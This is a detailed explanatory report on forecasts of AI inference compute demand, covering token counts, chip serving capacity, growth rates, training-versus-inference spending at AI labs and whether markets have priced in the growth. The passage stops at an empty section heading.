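# Forecasts of Demand for AI Inference Compute, and Whether Markets Have Priced Them In

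## What is inference compute, and what does “priced in” mean?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chatbot answer, a search summary or a line of code. Demand for inference compute is the amount of computing that users would buy for this purpose at a given price. Forecasts of its growth over the next ten years range from about tenfold, measured in dollars, to many thousandfold, measured in arithmetic operations. Chip makers, cloud companies and their lenders are spending based on such forecasts. Investors also have to ask whether the growth is "priced in", meaning that the prices of shares, debt and rented chips already reflect it. If it is, an investor who correctly predicts a surge in AI use may still earn no more than an ordinary return.

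### One request, from the user to the chip

When an office worker pastes a 6,000-word contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary, software first cuts the text into tokens, the units in which AI companies count input and output. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the contract comes to about 8,000 tokens and a 750-word summary to another 1,000. To produce the summary, chips in a data centre combine the tokens with the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. This computation is called inference. The developer set the weights earlier, during training, which is the computation that creates or improves a model, including the experiments behind it. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and then it ends, whereas inference recurs with each request. Lennart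 Heim, an AI policy researcher, told the magazine that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to a hundred times the computing.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, uses a request of this size as the worked example in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The example runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all 8,000 input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results in a cache. In the second stage, decoding, they produce the summary one token at a time, and for each new token they must fetch the weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory again. Prefill is heavy on arithmetic, but decoding requires so much data movement that the arithmetic units sit partly idle while the data arrives.

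Operators recover much of that waste by serving many users at once, because the rack can read the weights once for all of them. According to Epoch AI's figures, the rack's output rises until about 870 users share it, when arithmetic becomes the limit. When each request carries 25,000 tokens, a typical load for coding agents (programs that use a model to write software over many steps), the limit comes at 130 users.

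Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its weights to process each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. Each token therefore takes 64 billion operations, and the whole request takes roughly 580 trillion, excluding the extra work of relating each token to those before it. An Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can theoretically perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that rate, the request would take less than a third of a second of one chip's time.

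### Tokens, operations, chips, watts or dollars

Tokens are the natural unit for a company that bills by them, but the computing needed per token varies. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second when each request has 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion at 25,000 and 500 million at 128,000. A shift from chat to coding agents, which tend to have longer inputs, can therefore use much more computing while the number of output tokens barely changes.

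A simple count of chips can mislead, because a new chip does far more than an old one. Analysts therefore use H100-equivalents, which express any quantity of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, this is a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory, which often limits decoding. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that also rates chips on memory and on communication between chips. The choice of measure greatly affects estimates of growth. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for agents' requests grew 4.6-fold, while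 capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

Utilities and data-centre builders measure capacity in watts. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, so a forecaster who writes "ten gigawatts" has to say whether that means the chips or the whole data centre. Watts also understate the growth in computing, because newer chips do more computation per watt. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year.

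The gap between dollars and computation is even wider. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A buyer whose budget rose tenfold over that period could buy 1.7 times as many chips and 170 times as much computation. Those gains were unusually fast. Over the longer run, computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, and by 2025 one source of extra gains, the switch to less precise arithmetic, could add little more.

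The conversion from dollars to tokens is the least reliable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. The price at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, entirely because sellers kept releasing better models at similar prices. If those rates held for a decade, ten times the money would buy about 20 times as many tokens from the same model, or about 1,600 times as many at constant quality.

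Here is one imaginary decade, in which spending rises tenfold and these conversion rates hold:

| Unit | Growth in ten years | Rate behind the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 10-fold | Starting assumption |
| Watts | About 10-fold | Watts per dollar of chips stay flat (Epoch AI) |
| Operations | About 160-fold | Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years (Epoch AI) |
| Tokens at constant quality | About 1,600-fold | Price falls about 40% a year (Zhu) |

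The figure in the bottom row is very uncertain. Zhu's 95% interval for the yearly price fall would put it anywhere from 30-fold to 73,000-fold, and Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted decline in the price of a completed task. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found a much faster fall of 13-fold a year in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They track the cheapest model that reaches the score, whereas Zhu's index covers all models on sale. Compounding 13-fold for ten years gives a factor above a hundred billion, which is too large to be a credible forecast. Roodman and Bye also found that the fall slows for any one level of performance, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later.

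### What users want and what they get

In economics, demand is the quantity that buyers would purchase at each price, which is larger at lower prices. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Lower token prices raise total spending if the elasticity is above one and reduce it if the elasticity is below one. A forecast that revenue will rise because of falling prices alone therefore assumes an elasticity above one.

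The quantity served can fall well short of the quantity demanded. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that token demand, at current prices and for models of a fixed size, was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, two years would multiply demand by about 100 and capacity by less than 12. Sellers can respond by raising prices until demand falls to match capacity, or by holding prices and rationing. In late March 2026 some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that peak-hour sessions would use up their allowance faster. Heim attributed this to AI companies preferring, for now, to limit everybody's use rather than charge more. Peak hours matter because tokens can't be stored, so chips that sit idle at night do little to meet demand in the afternoon. In *AI Token Futures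 Market*, Xing (2026) compares tokens to electricity, which has to be consumed as it is produced.

Rationing also distorts usage statistics, because they then measure what companies could serve rather than what customers wanted. Epoch AI's tenfold figure is similarly limited because it comes largely from tokens that Google and other providers processed, which cannot exceed their capacity. Smaller models and more efficient serving must have closed part of the gap, as Epoch AI largely acknowledges. The figure is therefore better evidence of how many tokens a changing mix of models served than of demand for any fixed model.

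### Who gets paid

The user pays an AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which rents much of its computing from a cloud company. The cloud company is often a hyperscaler, one of the few firms, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, that own very large fleets of data centres. Other data-centre owners lease out buildings and power. Whoever equips the building buys chips from a designer, most often Nvidia, whose products supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Apart from Huawei, nearly all the designers have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, which joins the processor to high-speed memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Many of these companies must commit capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) long before they receive the users' money. TSMC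 announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year.

Growth in demand can enrich some companies in this chain but not others. Epoch AI estimates that the chips of four designers cost about $53 billion to produce in 2025, excluding data centres. Nvidia alone earned $111.0 billion in compute revenue between February and October of that year, according to Epoch AI's tabulation. The two figures cover different companies and months, but they still show that the designer kept a large share of what buyers paid. A new shortage can shift that share to other suppliers. By late 2025 high-speed memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production, which put memory makers in a strong position to raise prices.

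The size of a dollar forecast also depends on where in the supply chain it is measured. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis supposed that Anthropic would add $60 billion of revenue over ten months. At the margins then reported, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion more on compute, which would be revenue for the companies that rent it the capacity. At a rent of roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, that spending would pay for four more gigawatts, which power companies would have to supply.

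### A doubling that moves nothing

An event is priced in when an asset's market price already reflects it. When the event happens, the asset earns no abnormal return, which is a return above or below what investors normally earn for holding something that risky.

Suppose a company pays out all its profit once a year. Investors expect the next payment to be $5 a share and every later one to be $10, and they require a return of 10%. They discount future payments, which means that a payment C due in t years is worth C/(1 + r)ᵗ today, where r is the required return. A dollar due next year is therefore worth 1/1.10, or about 91 cents. The discounted payments add up to a share price of $95.45. A year later the $5 arrives, the share is worth $100, and its owner has earned exactly 10%. When profits then double, the price doesn't change, because buyers already paid for the doubling. The price jumped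 on the day investors first learned that profits would double. Before that, they would have paid only $50, because they expected $5 a year forever.

If profits instead rise only to $8 and look set to stay there, the share falls from $100 to $80, even though profits have grown by 60%.

A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today at a discount rate of 5% and $39 at 10%. The largest gains from compound growth come in the last years, so the share prices of companies relying on such growth depend on interest rates as well as on opinions about AI.

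### Why a price is not a forecast

The economist Eugene Fama set out the standard case for trusting market prices in a 1970 review. He called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. The reasoning is that anyone who spots a neglected fact can profit by trading on it, which moves the price. Most forecasts of inference demand are public, so on this view an investor gains no trading advantage by reading them.

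Economists have known for decades that this idea has limits. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all available information, because nobody could then earn back the cost of research. A trader who bets against an overpriced share may run out of money before the price corrects. Nobody can test whether a market is efficient without assuming what a normal return would be, so what looks like a mispricing may be an error in that assumption. Inference poses a further difficulty because investors buy claims on companies, not on inference itself. If the number of tokens sold rose a thousandfold while the price of each fell by the same factor, revenue would not change.

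Even a perfectly efficient price would be an average over scenarios, less a charge for risk. Suppose a share will be worth $400 in ten years if AI use booms, $100 if it grows steadily and $20 if it disappoints, and investors put the chances at 20%, 50% and 30%. The average is $136, which is not the share's value in any of the three cases. Safe government debt pays 4% a year, but investors want 10% from this share because it would probably do badly when much else they own did too. At 10%, they will pay $52 today. Investors who want only 4% and put the chances at 0.5%, 69.5% and 30% will also pay $52. An analyst who works backwards from a share price to the growth it requires (a reverse discounted cash flow) must therefore choose a discount rate first, and that choice can affect the result more than anything the analyst knows about AI.

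## How much inference is run today, and how fast is it growing?

No company publishes how many operations its chips perform for inference, so estimates start from the token counts that providers report. Google's is the longest public series. In his *I/O 2026* speech, Google's chief executive said that the company's models processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in the spring of 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026 (Pichai, 2026). The last figure is about 1.2 billion tokens a second.

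The total rose 49-fold in the first of those years and about sevenfold in the second. Growth also slowed within the second year. Google (2025) reported 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion in October. Volume had doubled in the two months to July, but it grew only 2.5-fold in the seven months after October, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year.

For the months since May, the best evidence comes from Google's APIs, which let developers and companies use its models in their own software. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, tabulates five quarters of API traffic: 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, then just over 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and nearly 32 billion, about a 4.6-fold rise in a year. At the latest rate, the APIs alone process 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, slightly more than all of Google's products together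 processed a year earlier. API customers generally choose and pay for this use, whereas Google decides how often an AI summary appears above search results.

### The world total

Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a technology research group, that all providers process a total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is 5 billion a second, four times Google's volume. Kostov's *The State of the AI Economy* reports a later Exponential View figure of over 30 quadrillion a month, or 11.4 billion a second. If volume grows tenfold a year, it would rise that much in about four months, so both figures could be right, but a change of method could also explain the increase.

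Chinese data favour the higher figure. *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026) reports that China used over 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. That is 5.8 billion a second, more than the lower estimate for the whole world. Other counts for China are much smaller. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) reports 140 trillion a day in July, and *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026), an analysis from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, cites trackers showing about 180 trillion in February. The three numbers don't fit a steady growth rate, so they probably cover different providers or dates. The world total for mid-2026 is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

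Exponential View also estimates that customers spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. Spread over 40 quadrillion tokens, that comes to 75 cents per million. Anthropic's largest models charged $25 to $30 per million output tokens in May, according to Matsuoka, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, charged 9 to 18 cents. The average token in these counts clearly isn't output from a leading model.

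### What a token count includes

Most of the tokens are input. In the contract example, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, output is a ninth of the total. Epoch AI thinks Google's count very likely includes both input and output. If so, at the same ratio, only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens a second would be output.

Coding agents raise the input count further because they resend the whole task history to the model at every step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, its requests contain 390,000 input tokens in total, but only 29,000 of them are new. The provider can store and reuse the intermediate results from earlier steps. It then does hardly any new prefill work for the repeated tokens and bills them at a discount as cached tokens. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of a coding agent's input is cached.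 A count that includes cached tokens can therefore grow much faster than the computation required.

Model size matters as much. A model that uses 3.2 billion weights per token needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.6. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies. In early December 2026, its *LLM Rankings* showed one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.8 trillion tokens a week, six times as many as the next model. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive model, came fourth. Matsuoka found that in late May Anthropic had about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens but 42% of its revenue. Anthropic's models probably used more than 11% of the computing, though price is a poor guide to computing because profit margins differ.

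Over the same months, customers were shifting to cheaper models. Models priced below $1 per million input tokens went from 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January to 41% in June, according to Matsuoka. Fortune (2026) reported in September that customers were switching to simpler models while AI labs cut prices, with OpenAI cutting the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. During such a shift, token volume can keep rising even if spending and compute use do not.

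Video distorts the count as well. By Matsuoka's figures a ten-second generated clip comes to 350,000 tokens, as many as 350 contract summaries.

### What the world's Blackwell chips could serve

Epoch AI based its estimates of serving capacity on the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These chips were enough for 48,000 racks of 72 and made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimates assume that every rack runs Kimi K2.6 and that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second.

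Chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes each stage of a request takes as long as the slower of the two. A GB200 rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and move 576 terabytes of data a second.

For the request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, prefill needs 512 trillion operations, at 64 billion per input token. The rack performs these in 0.7 milliseconds, and relating the tokens to one another brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The rack also takes 0.9 milliseconds to read the model's 500 gigabytes of weights, but it does this only once for all the requests in a batch. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds while reading the weights still takes about one, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

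Decoding, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move. The rack reads the weights once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds in total no matter how many users share the readings. At every step it also reads each user's cache of about 280 megabytes, which adds 0.5 milliseconds per user over the whole answer. The arithmetic also takes 0.5 milliseconds per user. With 100 users, data movement takes 918 milliseconds and arithmetic only 50.

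Operators exploit this difference. While one batch is decoding and the arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle, the rack does prefill for the next batch, a technique called chunked prefill. A full cycle for B users then takes whichever is longer:

- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- data movement: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Each cycle yields 1,000 × B output tokens. Working the formula through for four batch sizes gives:

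| Users sharing the rack | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 869 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 1,304 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 2,610 | 1,739 | 667,000 |

Going from one user to 870 multiplies output by 580 on the same hardware. Adding users beyond 870 only slows everyone down. The table also shows that, at full load, each output token takes four times as much arithmetic time as an input token, since the 8,000 input tokens take 1 millisecond and the 1,000 output tokens take half a millisecond.

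Epoch AI's article gives some of these figures inconsistently. In one place it puts the arithmetic for decoding at 0.3 milliseconds per user instead of 0.5, which would raise the ceiling to 770,000 tokens a second, reached at about 1,090 users. A fuller version of the model gives 610,000 tokens a second in one passage and 640,000 in another. That version includes speculative decoding, in which a small draft model generates several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each accepted token saves a reading of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that this raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 overall, but it helps only while memory bandwidth is the limit.

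All of these figures are too optimistic. At 870 users, the formula gives each user more than 750 tokens a second, whereas the commercial services that Epoch AI checked delivered about 30 to 60. Epoch AI therefore calibrated the model against InferenceX, a public collection of inference experiments run by SemiAnalysis. It used 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6, and compared the predicted and actual waits for the first token and for each later one. The uncalibrated model overestimated performance fivefold on average, though by less in the runs with the highest output. The model fit best with the chips running at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

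The output of a busy rack is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic, so only the 65% applies, which lowers 610,000 tokens a second to about 400,000. At that rate, the 27,000 GB200 racks would produce 10.8 billion tokens a second. The 21,000 GB300 racks, which can each do one and a half times as much arithmetic, would add 12.6 billion. The total is 23 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 billion. The estimate's weak point is that it applies the calibration to larger systems than those tested, since even the highest-output experiments ran on systems much smaller than a full 72-chip rack.

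The estimate of 20 billion applies only to requests with 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input and the same 1,000 tokens of output, capacity is a fortieth of that. An input 16 times as long needs 16 times as much arithmetic with the weights, but about 256 times as much to compare each token with all those before it. These comparisons take up less than a third of the prefill arithmetic at 8,000 tokens and most of it at 128,000. Each user's cache also becomes 16 times as large, and the rack has to read it for every token of output.

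### Comparing use with capacity

Epoch AI sets the world's 5 billion tokens a second against these capacities and concludes that the Blackwell chips could serve them all with a model like Kimi K2.6, except perhaps at the longest inputs. But the capacities count output alone. The 5 billion includes Google's traffic, which is probably mostly input, and if other providers count in the same way the comparison understates the spare capacity. Adding the input back gives a fairer one:

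| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | All tokens per second | Share needed for 5 billion a second | Share needed for 11.4 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 3% | 6% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 3% | 7% |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion | 8% | 18% |

The 40-fold range between short and long requests shrinks to less than threefold if we measure in all tokens. The counted traffic needs only a small share of the chips, even at the higher world estimate.

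That is hard to reconcile with the shortage Pichai (2026) described in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, when he told investors in July 2026 that Google was still "supply constrained". One possible explanation is that leading models need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5's output, and Epoch AI guesses that half of that price was profit margin while Kimi K2.6 was sold close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. If all 11.4 billion tokens a second came from such a model, they would take between a quarter and two-thirds of the Blackwell chips. But most tokens come from cheaper models, and the Blackwell chips are less than half of the world's computing power, so this explains only part of the gap. The rest must come from training, capacity that companies hold back for peak hours, chips that Nvidia had sold but customers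 had not yet switched on, or traffic that nobody counts.

Epoch AI also estimated the demand if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which is about 0.9 million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which pays for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, along with the input. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which suggests about 14 million daily users. If they all matched Meta's employees, they would need about 150 million output tokens a second, which Epoch AI rounds up to 200 million. If they all spent Apple's maximum on Kimi K2.6,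 they would need 4 billion. The Blackwell chips could meet even the higher demand at 25,000 tokens of input, but would fall far short at 128,000.

Epoch AI's upper range is far above current demand. At $300 a day for 250 working days, 14 million engineers would spend about $1 trillion a year, nearly nine times the annualized rate of all customers' spending on generative AI in early 2026. Meta is an extreme case, and even its level of use would cost less than that. SemiAnalysis puts Meta's use at 70 trillion tokens a month in February, worth close to $50,000 or more per employee per year at list prices, which would come to about $700 billion a year for 14 million engineers. SemiAnalysis also estimates that the top tenth of customers bring in most API revenue, so the typical customer uses far less. Epoch AI's upper range is better read as what engineers might use if tokens became much cheaper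 or much more valuable to employers.

### How fast the counts are growing

Yearly growth rates depend heavily on the count and the months chosen. OpenRouter handled about 5 trillion tokens a week in the spring of 2025 and over 31 trillion in late May 2026, according to Matsuoka. By early September the weekly total had reached 137 trillion, 20 times its level at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). The table converts each series to a yearly rate.

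| Count | Period | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products (Pichai) | Spring 2024 to May 2025 | 49-fold |
| Google, all products (Pichai) | May 2025 to May 2026 | 7-fold |
| Google, all products (Google, Pichai) | October 2025 to May 2026 | 4.7-fold |
| Google, APIs only (Rijo) | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold |
| Microsoft's Foundry service (Matsuoka) | January to March 2026 | 2.9-fold |
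| China (Matsuoka) | Mid-2025 to February 2026 | 15-fold |
| OpenRouter (Matsuoka) | Spring 2025 to May 2026 | About 6-fold |
| OpenRouter (EconoTimes) | January to early September 2026 | About 90-fold |

OpenRouter's recent growth is weak evidence of how fast inference is growing worldwide. The DeepSeek model at the top of its December ranking had lost 28% of its traffic in a week, a fall of 30 trillion tokens. The whole service handled about that many tokens in a week in May.

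Epoch AI estimated that token demand grows tenfold a year, based on totals from Google and Exponential View. Google's figures show only sevenfold growth in the year to May 2026, so the tenfold estimate depends mainly on Exponential View's total. Epoch AI's estimate of capacity growth is more reliable, because chip shipments and specifications are easier to track than tokens. As companies install more and better chips, the world's total arithmetic capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower rate limits the growth of inference capacity in the long run, and when Epoch AI modelled short and long requests separately, it found 3.4-fold growth for both.

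If tokens grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4-fold, and companies used their chips about as fully as before, then the average compute per token fell by about two-thirds in a year. Applying the tenfold rate to operations or chips would therefore overestimate their growth.

### Is underlying demand growing only two- to threefold?

Matsuoka reads the trackers as showing growth of four- to sevenfold a year, but argues that underlying demand is growing only two- to threefold.

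Part of the argument is that the counts include use that nobody chose or paid the full cost of. Google puts AI summaries into search results whether or not the user wants them, and some Chinese providers sell tokens below cost to win customers. Another part is that workloads move between platforms. When a developer switches from buying directly from OpenAI to using OpenRouter, OpenRouter's count rises but the world's total doesn't. The effect could be large because OpenRouter started so small. In late 2025 it handled just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion in October, according to the venture capital firm a16z. If a tenth of OpenAI's API traffic had moved to OpenRouter, OpenRouter's volume would nearly have doubled.

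Matsuoka also expects customers to cut waste. On OpenRouter, agents overtook human users around February 2026, and they use about 15 times as many tokens per request. Much of this comes from rereading old context, which companies can trim once they watch their spending. According to Matsuoka, they began to do this in the second quarter of 2026, when many stopped encouraging heavy token use and started metering it. The published growth rates come from just before that change, and companies tend to publish token counts when they are impressive.

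Efficiency gains slow the growth of computing further. Matsuoka estimates that the data chips must move per token falls by about 30% a year, as engineers compress caches, store weights less precisely and send easy requests to smaller models. If the number of tokens grew two- to threefold a year, the memory traffic that limits decoding would then grow only 1.4- to 2.1-fold.

Matsuoka gives good reasons to distrust the headline rates, but he doesn't estimate the size of each bias, so "two- to threefold" is a judgement. A bias inflates growth only if its share of the total is increasing. Some of his objections are about the value of inference rather than its quantity. An AI summary that nobody asked for still occupies a chip, so it belongs in an estimate of how much inference companies run, even if it should be left out of a forecast of what customers will pay for. One of his points implies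 that the trackers understate growth, because they miss the open models that companies increasingly run on their own hardware, where no provider counts the tokens.

Matsuoka wanted two quarters of data from after the spring of 2026 before drawing a conclusion about the slowdown. The first results don't show one. Google's API traffic grew by about 40% between the second and third quarters, roughly the same pace as in the previous three quarters. If sustained, that would be nearly fourfold growth a year. But Fortune reported that an index of spending on language models had started to fall by June, which is consistent with customers buying more tokens at lower prices.

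Whether two- to threefold growth would be slow depends on how much capacity the industry adds. Matsuoka calculates that token demand must roughly double each year to keep the planned data centres busy, but he assumes that total capacity will grow only 2.6-fold by 2029. On Epoch AI's trend, capacity grows by more than that every year. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year and the data moved per token kept falling by 30% a year, token demand would have to grow almost fivefold annually to keep the chips as busy as they are now. Token use on Google's APIs grew at close to that rate over the past year, while Microsoft's Foundry service, at its early-2026 pace, was growing much more slowly.

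## How is compute divided between training and inference?

Token counts measure only part of the work done by the world's AI chips, and much of the rest is training. Many chips can do either job, so a lab can gain inference capacity without buying anything by moving chips from training to serving customers. A forecast of inference compute therefore needs an assumption about the split. Published estimates of inference's share range from about a quarter of one lab's compute in 2024 to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, as predicted by the consulting firm Deloitte. These estimates differ largely because they count different things.

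### What OpenAI and Anthropic spent

The most detailed figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI took them from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was an accounting charge that spread the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research spending to $2 billion and the total to $6.8 billion, with 26% going to inference. If the cost was spread over three years, inference's share would be 23%. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

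Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released, took about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the company's research and training budget. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. For GPT-4.5's final run, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Inference makes up 78% of combined spending if only the final runs are counted as training, but 26% if all research is included.

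OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its cloud bill that year was $16.3 billion, so inference spending rose from $1.8 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion, while R&D spending rose from $5 billion to about $8 billion.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of compute spending that went to inference fell. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion on inference, which puts inference at 40% of the total. The inference figure is derived from Anthropic's reported gross margin, and it is too high if serving customers involved costs other than compute. Anthropic's IPO filing reported compute spending of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers,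 as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The share spent on inference fell even though Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

| Lab and period | Compute spending | Share spent on inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About 50% |
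| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | About 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Under 33% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's inference shares aren't strictly comparable, because the two labs have different arrangements with the cloud companies that sell their models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and books all the revenue. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, Microsoft paid for the computing and OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue. At Epoch AI's high estimate, this inference, which isn't counted in OpenAI's share, used computing equal to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Including it would raise OpenAI's 2025 inference share from 50% to 60% and widen the gap with Anthropic.

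### One lab, five labs or the whole cloud

OpenAI and Anthropic have a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These add up to 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were operational if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. The five labs therefore had 38% of the world's operational AI compute in the first case and about half in the second.

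Inference's share of compute depends heavily on the denominator. OpenAI's inference used about 870,000 H100-equivalents, which was half of OpenAI's compute but only about 5% of a total of 16 million.

Much of the remaining compute also goes to inference, but of a different kind. By outside estimates, Meta used about half its chips in mid-2025 for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements to show. These run constantly, and nobody pays for their output by the token. Google assigns about half its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Gemini. Smaller labs and firms running open models also use some of the remaining compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the five labs have 38% of the world's compute and devote 45% of it to inference, while everybody else devotes 75%. The world share is then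 64%, close to Deloitte's two-thirds, even though the labs use more compute for R&D than for inference. Because the 64% includes other kinds of inference, such as recommender systems, forecasters shouldn't apply it to language models when estimating future spending on them.

ABI Research's *Cloud AI Inference Workload Capacity Consumption to Surpass Training by 2033* uses a third denominator, the power that AI workloads draw in the cloud. The market-research firm expects inference to overtake training only in 2033 and to reach 46 gigawatts in 2035, or 56% of the total, against 36 gigawatts for training. Of those 36 gigawatts, 21 are for fine-tuning, in which a company adjusts an existing model with its own data, and only about 13 are for training new foundation models. Most discussions of what the labs do leave out fine-tuning, and without it inference would use more than three times as much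 power as training.

ABI Research's starting point seems too low. Its forecast of 46 gigawatts of inference in 2035, with 42% annual growth, implies 1.4 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI alone ended that year with 1.9 gigawatts, about half of it for inference, and an OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4. Inference at those two labs would come to about 1.5 gigawatts, which exceeds ABI's implied total before counting Google, Microsoft or anyone else. ABI also gives 42% as the growth rate for audio generation, supposedly the fastest-growing type of inference. Total inference can't grow that fast over the same period unless every type does. ABI's crossover date of 2033 therefore deserves little weight.

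### Why an even split might be cheapest

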